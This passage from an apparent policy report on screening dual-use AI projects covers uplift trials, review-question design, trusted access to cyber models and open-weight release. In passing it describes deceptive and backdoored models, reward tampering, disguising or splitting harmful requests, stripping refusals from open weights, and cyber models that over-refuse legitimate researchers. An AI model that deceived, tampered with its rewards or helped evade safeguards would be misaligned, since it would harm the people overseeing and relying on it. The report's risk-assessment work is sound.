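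Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind considered other developers' safeguards when deciding how strong their own had to be. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI reasoned that such a competitor would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. It promised to confirm the facts rigorously, announce any change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind argued that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

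Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, which companies struggle to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

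Even a correct assessment might not justify weaker safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. Accidents differ from misuse because a second chatbot that gives the same harmful health advice as the first harms additional people. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers.

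A reviewer can still take account of a competitor's model when the claim about it is specific enough to check. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak, which a tester could check by running both models on the same code. If an applicant writes only that "similar tools exist," a reviewer can't test the claim.

### The objection to marginal risk

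The AI researcher David Krueger rejects measuring marginal uplift altogether. He imagines a laboratory that handles viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Nobody would excuse it on the grounds that another laboratory was just as careless. He also thinks the approach undermines cooperation between developers, who should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

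His objection is strongest when the total risk is high. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing the same disaster. The total risk is 9.6%, and each developer adds about 0.9 points to it. If each has a 20% chance instead, the total is 89%, but any one developer adds only 2.7 points, because one of the other nine would probably cause the disaster anyway. All ten would therefore meet a 3-point limit on added risk.

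The reply is that refusing a project that adds no risk does not make anyone safer. If anyone can already download a model that breaks into networks as well as the intrusion group's does, blocking the group leaves attackers as capable as before and takes a tool away from security testers. A committee that looked only at total risk would also flag every project built on a capable model, including the hospital's summariser.

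The reply is convincing for a university committee, which has to choose between projects and can't remove models that are already public. It is much weaker for a leading AI company, whose releases help determine what is available next year. A government has even less excuse for treating the current level as given, because it can restrict all developers at once. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptably high, which requires somebody to measure it against a fixed baseline.

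### What the trials found

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group a model, give a similar group only the baseline tools, and compare the results. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tests that people take at a computer. Anthropic has published smaller trials in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

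| Trial | With a model | Without | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, summer 2025 | 77 novices | 76 novices | Finished three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | 57 novices in all | | Accuracy on computer-based tests | 4.16 times as accurate with a model (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists | 6 biologists | Critical failures in a written plan, out of 18 | Average of 4.3 with the model, significantly better than without |
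| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 7 chemists | 3 chemists | Experts' ratings of written plans | Significant uplift |

In the Active Site study, participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled parts of making a virus. One group could use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with the safety filters off, and the other could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

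Four people with chatbots finished the core tasks, as did five without. The difference in completion rates is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7, so the trial does not show whether the chatbots' effect is above or below a 3-point limit.

Other results suggest that the chatbots helped somewhat. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

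These modest effects contrast with the models' test scores. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices may not have known what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The much larger uplift in the computer-based tests fits this explanation, because participants there didn't have to do hands-on work. If a review question specifies only "biology tasks", an applicant could cite whichever result is more convenient.

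In Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a plan, and graders looked for 18 failures, each of which would have made the plan unworkable. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for a group of ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in any group wrote a complete plan, so if success means a workable plan, the measured uplift was zero, even though the plans had improved. Average failure counts can show that a model is getting closer to a dangerous level, but the ratio between them doesn't measure how much the model raises the chance of success.

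Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it. Five runs is a very small sample, but the result suggests the biologists contributed little to the written plans. If so, a less skilled person might have obtained plans of similar quality.

By June 2026, Anthropic's test results for Mythos 5 were more worrying. In a harmless exercise about protecting crops, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using the model. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. This gives some reason to think that the model had removed much of the specialists' advantage, but it doesn't show that the generalists were better, because the same result would occur by chance one time in five if all six teams were equally good. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but could probably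 speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic relied on expert ratings and a similar exercise. The experts used a scale with explicit comparisons, from 0 for nothing beyond "textbooks/simple web search" to 4 for the help of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. In the crop exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but such self-reports are much weaker evidence than a comparison with an actual control group.

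### What trials of this size can miss

Active Site planned its trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Far fewer succeeded in both groups. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should guard mainly against missing a real uplift. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, researchers should test whether they can rule out an uplift of that size. Active Site's trial does fairly well by this standard. The upper end of its interval is 2.62, which is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for those novices, tasks and models.

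A fivefold increase may be too lenient a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a human-caused outbreak being twice as likely. This estimate is only their judgment, but a funder might reasonably want to act well before uplift reaches fivefold. A trial would need about 715 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a twofold rise from 5% to 10%.

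Rare successes are even harder to detect. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 people tried, the model would add 90 successes. But if only 77 people tried with the model, there would be a 93% chance that none would succeed. Researchers can learn more by recording how far each person gets, as Active Site did, though someone who completes more steps may still fail at the last one.

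The choice of participants and tasks also limits the results. Active Site tested novices, so its trial provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a model's mistakes and may already be closer to success. Anthropic tested scientists, but on written plans, which leave out the difficulty of carrying them out. Active Site's tasks also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or less than it did with the tasks tested.

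Trial results also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 came less than a year later. An applicant who cites the 2025 trial to show that a current model is harmless is relying on evidence about earlier models.

Small trials of the same model can give different results. Vaccaro and colleagues list two in which people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The uplift ratio was 2.1 and statistically significant in one, but 1.5 and not significant in the other. A trial's conditions may affect its results as much as the model does. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier Anthropic trial made fewer critical errors than those who later used Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16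 hours over four days instead of three.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a better design that compares people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model alone. The model-alone group shows whether the person contributes anything. They also suggest using results from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its test scores, so that researchers can save large trials for models that look dangerous. Such predictions need checking, especially for physical work, given the gap between o3's scores and the novices' results.

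### Wording the question

Few applicants can run a trial with hundreds of people, but many can run their system on a set of harmless test tasks. For hacking, where a model can do most of the work itself, the funder could supply a copy of a small hospital's network and ask:

> "Give the system to someone with no security training and a budget of $1,000. In how many of 20 attempts do they break into the attached test network within a day? How many attempts succeed if they instead use (a) the best model that anyone could download on 31 December 2023, and (b) the best model that anyone can download today? Name the models and attach the records."

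The question specifies an actor, an outcome, a baseline date and the evidence, and it requires both comparisons. Question B, the earlier example about tasks that "freely available tools" could not complete, has only the current comparison, so a long series of small steps would have passed. The funder could measure both baselines itself and publish the scores, updating the current one every few months. Each applicant would then have to test only one system and could not choose a convenient comparison. Twenty attempts can reveal only large differences, so the funder should treat a close result as unclear and ask for more attempts.

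If the system barely improves on the 2023 model, it will rarely improve much on today's best, and the reviewer can move on to other risks. If it improves greatly on both, the project should go to full review. How large an improvement should count depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous project compared with reviewing a safe one needlessly.

The remaining case is a system far ahead of the 2023 model but level with today's best. The project may change little by itself, so it need not get top priority. The reviewer should confirm that the intended actor could download the rival model and use it as easily as the new system. The funder should also report the score to whoever tracks the total risk, because the chance of success climbs from 5% to 17.5% through a series of projects with this same answer.

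## Questions about intent and context

Two groups can build systems that get the same score on a test network but pose very different risks. One group might run its system for six hospitals that want their defences tested, while the other might post its system online for anyone to download. Both might describe their work as "a tool for security testers". To tell the two projects apart, a reviewer needs to know what each group is trying to do and who will be able to use the result.

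### Why a declared purpose separates so little

A security tester who is asked for the purpose of a project writes that it will help companies find flaws in their networks. A thief who wants the same approval writes the same sentence, because it is easy to write and more likely to be approved than the truth. If dangerous and safe applicants give this answer equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't help reviewers tell them apart.

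Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it carries no direct penalty and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a person with private information sending such a message to a second person, who then makes a decision that affects both. The message can reveal more when the two people want similar things.

Their best-known example can be adapted to risk review. Suppose a project's danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The reviewer wants the level of scrutiny to match the danger, but the applicant always wants a fixed amount less. If that amount is 0.1, the applicant can credibly send at most two messages, which mean "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". If the amount is 0.25 or more, the reviewer learns nothing from any message.

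An answer that is easy to fake can be informative when it comes from a university that fears a disaster almost as much as the funder does. It is least informative when it comes from a team with something to hide, which is the team the reviewer most needs to find.

The same problem arises when people use a finished model. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* points out that someone can disguise a harmful request by adding "In order to test for bugs in my own system" or by splitting it into steps that each look harmless.

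Even a sincere answer about intent covers only the person who gives it. The network-intrusion group may want to help security testers, but a stranger who downloads its model may not share that aim.

### Classing research by what it could do

One response is to ignore stated intent. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose this for research on deceptive AI systems in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. The EU's AI Act bans some of these systems from the market but exempts research, and they found no established rules for handling it. Their scheme copies biosafety levels, under which a laboratory takes the same precautions with a pathogen whether or not it is working on a vaccine.

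A reviewer gives a project five scores from 1 to 4, based on what could happen if someone misused it:

- how many of five ethical principles the misuse would compromise
- how severe the harm would be
- how hard it would be to reverse
- how many people it could affect
- how vulnerable those people are

The highest score sets the project's level. At level 3, researchers building a deceptive system must also develop ways to detect and counter its deception. At level 4, they must also notify a regulator, commission an outside security audit and restrict what they publish.

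Starace and colleagues applied the scheme to eight published projects.

| Project | Five scores, in the order above | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Two bots that bluff in games with fixed moves | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (both) | 1 |
| Two bots that deceive players through conversation | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 (both) | 2 |
| A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user | 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 3 |
| A model with a hidden trigger that survives safety training | 3, 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3 |
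| Training that leads a model from flattery to tampering with its own rewards | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 4 |
| A system that hides benefits to companies in draft laws | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 4 |

The levels differ between projects, so they are more informative than the answer to "could this be misused?" A reviewer can also assign them without guessing at anyone's motives.

But the four projects at levels 3 and 4 all investigated how AI systems can deceive or misbehave, which is work that defenders need. Starace and colleagues accept that such work can be placed at these levels. They argue that other people can use a published method whatever its inventor intended, so the safeguards should depend on what those people could do with it.

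That is a good argument about safeguards but a weaker one for choosing which projects to review first, because the severity score deliberately leaves out how likely the harm is. A laboratory that keeps its hidden-trigger model on a locked server could therefore get the same severity level as a group that posts one online.

The comparison with biosafety also has a limit, because biosafety levels mainly protect against accidents. A dropped flask is equally dangerous whatever the scientist hoped to learn. The risk of deliberate misuse does depend on the people involved, so the United States also regulates who may hold the most dangerous pathogens.

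Purpose is hard to remove entirely from review questions. The scheme covers only systems that deceive intentionally, and the reviewer judges intent from a system's design. One of the two conversational bots was Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its makers wanted honest dialogue, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that a review at the design stage would not have flagged it.

Using the highest score can also produce false alarms. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on every dimension, and a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of scoring each one too high. The project will be rated above level 2 about 41% of the time. Starace and colleagues scored all the projects themselves, so it is unclear how often other reviewers would agree with their scores.

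A funder could use such levels to set minimum safeguards and still ask about intent when deciding which proposals to read first. For the questions about intent, the funder would need answers harder to invent than a statement of purpose.

### Facts that are costly to fake

A requirement helps separate honest applicants from dishonest ones if honest applicants can meet it more easily. An application fee doesn't help, because both pay the same amount. A record of published security research is much more useful, because a genuine researcher already has one, while an impostor would have to spend years building one or steal someone's identity.

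| Instead of asking | Ask for |
|---|---|
| "Are you a legitimate organisation?" | The registered name, the owners and an identity check on the person responsible |
| "Do you have relevant experience?" | Three earlier projects, with someone outside the team who can confirm each one |
| "Is this for defensive use?" | The first three customers, a contact at each, and their written permission to test their networks |

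The reviewer can phone the customers. A hostile government could still set up a front company with a convincing history, so this check makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. Knowing who the customers are is also little help in judging a model that anyone can download.

A user's behaviour over time is another useful signal. Irregular contrasts a new user who immediately requests advanced attack techniques with a long-standing user who has a record of defensive research. It also recommends stricter checks on users who request more advanced techniques, since most people who need expert-level help work for known organisations that can pass these checks.

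### How large a penalty has to be

Audits can make a false answer costly even when the question itself is easy to lie about. Suppose an applicant gains 100 from falsely answering "no" to a question about danger. The funder audits a quarter of these answers, and an audit catches 60% of lies, so a liar has a 15% chance of being caught. A liar who is caught loses the 100 and pays a penalty. Lying pays on average only if:

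0.85 × 100 > 0.15 × penalty

It is therefore no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about 567. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain times the chance of escape, divided by the chance of getting caught.

| Gain from lying | Answers audited | Lies an audit catches | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 60% | 567 |
| 100 | 5% | 60% | 3,233 |
| 100 | 25% | 5% | 7,900 |
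| 1,000 | 25% | 60% | 5,667 |

A funder that asked "Do you intend to cause harm?" might face the situation in the third row. An auditor can rarely prove what someone intended, so the penalty for lying would have to be enormous. "Has anyone outside the team received a copy of the model?" is much easier to audit, because there may be download records and emails.

The 25% rate matches the upper limit for audits in the July 2026 US policy on life-science research. The policy's penalty, loss of federal funding, is a serious threat to someone with a career to protect but not to an applicant using a false name, so identity checks have to come before the audits.

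Audits can also lead funders to punish honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are dangerous and lie, and auditors wrongly judge 2% of truthful answers to be false. On average, the funder would catch one or two liars and wrongly accuse about five honest applicants. The funder should therefore investigate an audit finding before imposing a penalty.

### Who gets access to hacking models

AI companies now use facts about people to decide who can get help with hacking. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI announced a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users answers that the model would refuse others. The programme began in February 2026. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI reasoned that the risk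 depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a request for a working attack on a published software flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on, but it would not attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more thoroughly vetted users, did attack a live system when asked. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking.

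OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, is similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of access | Blue and Red | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| Open to individual applicants | Blue only | Defense only |
| What individuals must provide | Proof of identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Proof of identity, a paid plan, a description of their work and a signed statement about their security controls |
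| Permitted targets | Systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test | The organisation's own systems, with separate approval for work on customers' systems |

Reviewers can learn more about an applicant from some of these requirements than from others. The description of the work is weak evidence unless someone checks it, because a dishonest applicant can easily write a false one. A security key costs an attacker about as much as it costs a defender, so reviewers can infer little about intent from it. Security keys are still worth requiring because they make it harder for a thief to take over a trusted user's account.

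Monitoring can catch people who pass the checks and then misuse the model. Anthropic generally requires users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. OpenAI said from the start that vetting alone would not be enough.

Neither company's published rules include an error rate, so the evidence of wrongful refusals comes mostly from individual complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic's safeguards cut off security researchers mid-task and could then reject even a simple follow-up message because of the earlier conversation.

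AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and the company approved three hours later. According to the newsletter, early approvals seemed to favour applicants with published work, conference talks or a security firm with customers. These are good signals because they are hard to fake, but a talented student or someone whose employer forbids publication may have none of them.

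Other refusals have little to do with the applicant's intentions. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for its highest level of access. An honest defender could fail such a review because of the country it is based in.

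In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's checks to those of banks, which learn what is normal for each customer so that unusual activity stands out. But professional security testers attack systems as part of their normal work, so a check on activity alone will flag them along with criminals.

When few applicants are attackers, even a fairly accurate programme can refuse many more legitimate applicants than attackers. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and the checks stop 75% of attackers and 10% of everyone else. The company would refuse 15 attackers and 998 legitimate applicants, or about 67 legitimate applicants for each attacker, and would admit the other five attackers. A refused applicant would therefore still be very unlikely to be an attacker, and a quick appeal would mostly help legitimate applicants.

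Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program don't cover biology, but a company could use similar checks there. For example, registration with the Federal Select Agent Program would be hard to fake, but few organisations doing legitimate biology are registered. A company that accepted only registered organisations would repeat the mistake of shutting out people who lack the right credentials.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

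In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for asking about context. One example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. To be sure a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

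Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model usually lacks the information needed to recognise misuse, so most defences belong elsewhere, such as in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also say red-teamers should stop testing whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes", and look for early signs of new attacks instead.

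Their argument works best for models that supply one harmless-looking piece of a larger plan. A system that carries out a whole attack has much more of the context. If someone tells it to enter a hospital's network, copy the patient files and hide the evidence, it has good reason to refuse, although the user may falsely claim to have the hospital's permission.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the points it answers but rejects any blanket rule. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the way people deploy it.

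Reviewers have the strongest reason to examine the model itself when a developer releases the weights, because the weights outlast the context in which the developer first used them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer can no longer monitor or recall a downloaded copy, and that whoever downloads it can remove the safeguards and connect the model to other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers can't make users of open models install a fix.

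Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the same account, which is much easier than judging each request alone. They also wanted evidence of how well monitoring works in practice, but companies had published little of it.

A reviewer can assess a hosted system in the context the applicant describes, if the applicant must report changes. For downloadable weights, the reviewer should assume that anyone could use the model, with any tools and without its safeguards. The model's abilities, and what they add to those of other downloadable models, then matter much more than the developer's plans. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise argues that everything a developer does before such a release matters more because the release is irreversible.

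### Facts about context that a reviewer can check

The table turns five facts about context into questions.

| Fact | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use the system, and what do you check before you let them in? | Sign-up rules, and a trial application by the reviewer |
| Reversibility | If you discovered serious misuse today, how soon could you disable every copy? | Hosting records and the result of a shutdown drill |
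| Number of users | How many people will have access after a month, and after a year? | Contracts and account records |
| Connected tools | Can the system run code, reach other computers or spend money without a person's approval? | The system's permission settings |
| Tests of safeguards | Who outside the team tried to defeat the safeguards, for how long, and may they publish the results? | The testers' report and contract |

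**Reversibility** is a good first question because it affects most of the other answers. A developer can release a model in stages to look for problems before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines, an AI company that favours open models, recommends staged releases and support for defenders in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The early stages can reveal problems in time to cancel publication of the weights, but they can't undo it afterwards.

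**The number of users** matters because a tiny share of a large group can be many people. If one user in 100,000 would attempt an attack, a service with 10 million users would have about 100 such users, while a hospital system with 200 doctors would very likely have none. A large user base should not be a flag by itself, since a successful homework tutor also has millions of users. It becomes important when the system also gives attackers a large uplift.

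**Connected tools** may let a model carry out an attack that it could otherwise only describe, for example by running programs and reaching the internet. *AI as systems not just models* compares a model to a car engine, which does nothing until someone turns the key, and points out that people deploy whole systems. An approval should therefore list the permitted tools, and the applicant should have to return for review before adding more.

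**Tests of safeguards** are more convincing when the testers don't benefit from a reassuring result. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer has little reason to build the strongest possible attack with its own model, because it might then have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous. Outside testers have less incentive to hold back. The question covers publication because Goldstein and Sastry warn that companies often require these testers to sign confidentiality agreements, which may deter them from speaking out.

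The five answers overlap, because if anyone can download the weights, the developer can't check who uses them, count the users, limit the tools or recall the model. A reviewer should treat these answers as little more than one warning.

### Learning from real misuse

Goldstein and Sastry sort evidence about malicious use into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task at all. Performance is how well it does the task, including how cheaply and reliably, and how it compares with the alternatives. Observed use is whether people actually use it for that purpose.

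In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. This was evidence of plausibility, but nobody compared the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. Another study provided evidence of performance. Researchers sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the model's letters only slightly less often. Neither study shows that anyone was misusing AI in these ways.

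Real misuse can differ from what experts expect. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US officials in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest examining the application, the actor and the frequency of any misuse. Suppose the developer of the homework tutor expected pupils to cheat but discovers that fraudsters are using it to write messages that appear to come from schools. Each detail should change a different part of the review:

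- The application is fraud, so the reviewer should ask for a test of how well the tutor writes such messages.
- The actors are experienced fraudsters, so the baseline should be the tools that they already use, not those of a beginner.
- If the developer found 400 accounts instead of one, the reviewer should treat the problem as more urgent and ask how people get accounts.

The discovery shows that the fraudsters thought the tutor was worth using, which no laboratory test can show. It doesn't establish marginal uplift, because they might have sent equally good messages without the tutor.

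The absence of known misuse is informative only if someone would probably have noticed misuse. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals are using a system for a particular harm. If the developer hosts the system and its monitoring has a 70% chance of catching such misuse within a year, a year with no detected cases should lower the estimate to about 7%. If the weights are public and the chance of detection is only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

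*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests looking for misuse of open models indirectly, by studying abuse of similar hosted systems and watching modified versions that people post publicly. Neither method would reveal much about someone who runs a private copy at home.

Known cases may also be unrepresentative. Goldstein and Sastry warn that the record will be biased if undetected misuse differs from detected misuse, and that collecting more public cases can make the bias worse. For instance, if careless criminals get caught more often than skilled ones, a reviewer who relies on the record will underestimate what skilled criminals do with AI.

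A form could therefore ask:

> "What misuse of this system, its earlier versions or similar systems do you know of? For each case, state what the person did, what kind of person they were and how often it happened. Describe how you looked for misuse, and state what share of test cases your monitoring caught."

The last sentence prevents applicants who never looked from getting credit for finding nothing, much as export rules penalise companies that avoid learning about their customers. It also gives the reviewer a detection rate to use in the calculation above. An earlier version's clean record should count for little if the new version is much more capable, because criminals who had no use for the old one may want the new one.

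## A set of review questions tried on four projects

A funder could fit questions about harm, uplift, access and later changes on one page. The form below is an illustration that no organisation has used or tested. Each row pairs a weak question with a rewrite.

| Subject | Weak question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and actor | Could someone misuse the project? | What is the most serious harm that someone could plausibly cause with the result? Describe that person's skills, money, helpers and time. |
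| Obstacle | Could it help a malicious person? | What stops this person today, and how would your project get them past it? Write "no single obstacle" if that is the honest answer. |
| Comparison | Do similar tools exist? | In how many of 20 attempts does such a person complete our harmless test task with your system? How many with the best model of 31 December 2023, and with the best tool they could get today? |
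| Evidence | Have you considered the risks? | Which tests support your answers? What result, written down before the test, would have changed them? |
| Access | Will you encourage responsible use? | Who can get the system or method, and what do you check first? |
| Undoing release | Will you respond to reports of misuse? | How long would it take to disable every copy? Attach the record of a drill. |
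| Changes | Will you keep the risks under review? | Which changes to the training, tools, users or type of release would make these answers wrong? You must return before making them. |

Real forms often mix the two kinds of question. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Dutch web form with 15 questions for people who work with microbes. One question, which a virologist can usually answer, is whether the research is likely to change which hosts a microbe can infect. Another is whether misuse of the research could contribute to harmful consequences for society, and with some imagination the answer could be yes for almost any project. Researchers can also answer "unknown", which they should then discuss with an adviser. A funder should copy this option, because applicants who have to choose between yes and no may guess.

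The rewritten question about harm covers skills, money, helpers and time because a tester needs these details. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists six attributes of an attacker that developers should specify before they test a model: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Its author, James Zhang, read the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker, while Magic described one with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate.

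Zhang compares settling these details in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. The rewritten question about evidence applies the same idea to results. If a team has already written down which score would be worrying, it can't choose an easier standard after seeing the score.

### Four projects, two forms

Suppose four teams apply to the funder:

- A university team has a training method that makes language models better at reasoning in general. It has tried the method on small models and wants to publish it.
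- A company has built an assistant that helps biologists design proteins, which customers would use over the internet.
- Another company runs an agent that finds flaws in software, and plans to sell access to businesses that defend their own networks.
- A fourth team wants to publish the weights of a general-purpose model that is some months behind the leading ones.

All four teams can honestly answer yes to all seven questions in the weak form. Someone could misuse any of the projects, similar tools exist for each, and every team has considered the risks. The committee receives 28 yeses, so it can't tell the projects apart.

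The next table has invented answers to the rewritten questions.

| Subject | Reasoning method | Biology assistant | Flaw-finding agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and actor | No particular harm or person | A trained biologist designs a more harmful toxin | A criminal with a customer's stolen password breaks into a hospital | A small gang extorts money from hospitals |
| Obstacle | No single obstacle | Finding a specialist in protein design | Finding flaws that nobody has reported | The refusals and monitoring on hosted models |
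| Successes in 20 attempts | Not tested | 11 (2023 model: 2; today's best: 9) | 15 (2023 model: 0; today's best: 6) | 9 (2023 model: 0; today's best download: 7) |
| Evidence | Scores of small models; no deciding result | Designs only, no laboratory work; 14 successes would have limited sales | An outside test; 6 or fewer would have allowed wider sales | The team's own test; 12 would have delayed release |
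| Access | Anyone who reads the paper | Staff of 60 laboratories, confirmed by their employers | 30 firms that prove they own the network | Anyone |
| Undoing release | Impossible | One hour | Ten minutes | Impossible |
| Changes | Use on a leading model | A link to laboratory robots | Sales to individuals | A version with added tools |

**The flaw-finding agent** has the strongest evidence of uplift. If it were no better than today's best tool, a gap as large as 15 to 6 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The company checks its customers well, so a full review can focus on what a thief could do with a customer's password. For example, the reviewers could log in as a customer and try to point the agent at a network the customer doesn't own.

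**The biology assistant** barely beats today's best tool, and 20 attempts are too few to show whether the difference is real. But the possible harm is the worst of the four, and the team has no evidence about laboratory work. The committee needs a biologist to judge whether design is the step that stops attackers. If most would fail later, in the laboratory, better designs might add little danger.

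**The open-weight model** also has a small measured uplift, but its developer can't check users or withdraw it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button". The choice of comparison matters a great deal, because if the best hosted model succeeds 14 times in 20, comparing the open-weight model only with that one would make it look harmless.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with both a closed model and other open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both areas. But it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open models. A reviewer who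 saw only the comparison with o3 would have missed that possible increase. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

The fourth team should also test its model with the refusals trained away, even though the gang it describes might not know how to do that. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the research organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, points out that one skilled group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

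The rewritten form gives the committee a different next step for each project. It has time for only one full review this month and should probably choose the agent. Meanwhile, it could ask the fourth team to offer its model only through its own servers, so that nothing irreversible happens while the application waits. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely through hosted services, and finally by releasing the weights.

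### The reasoning method as the hard case

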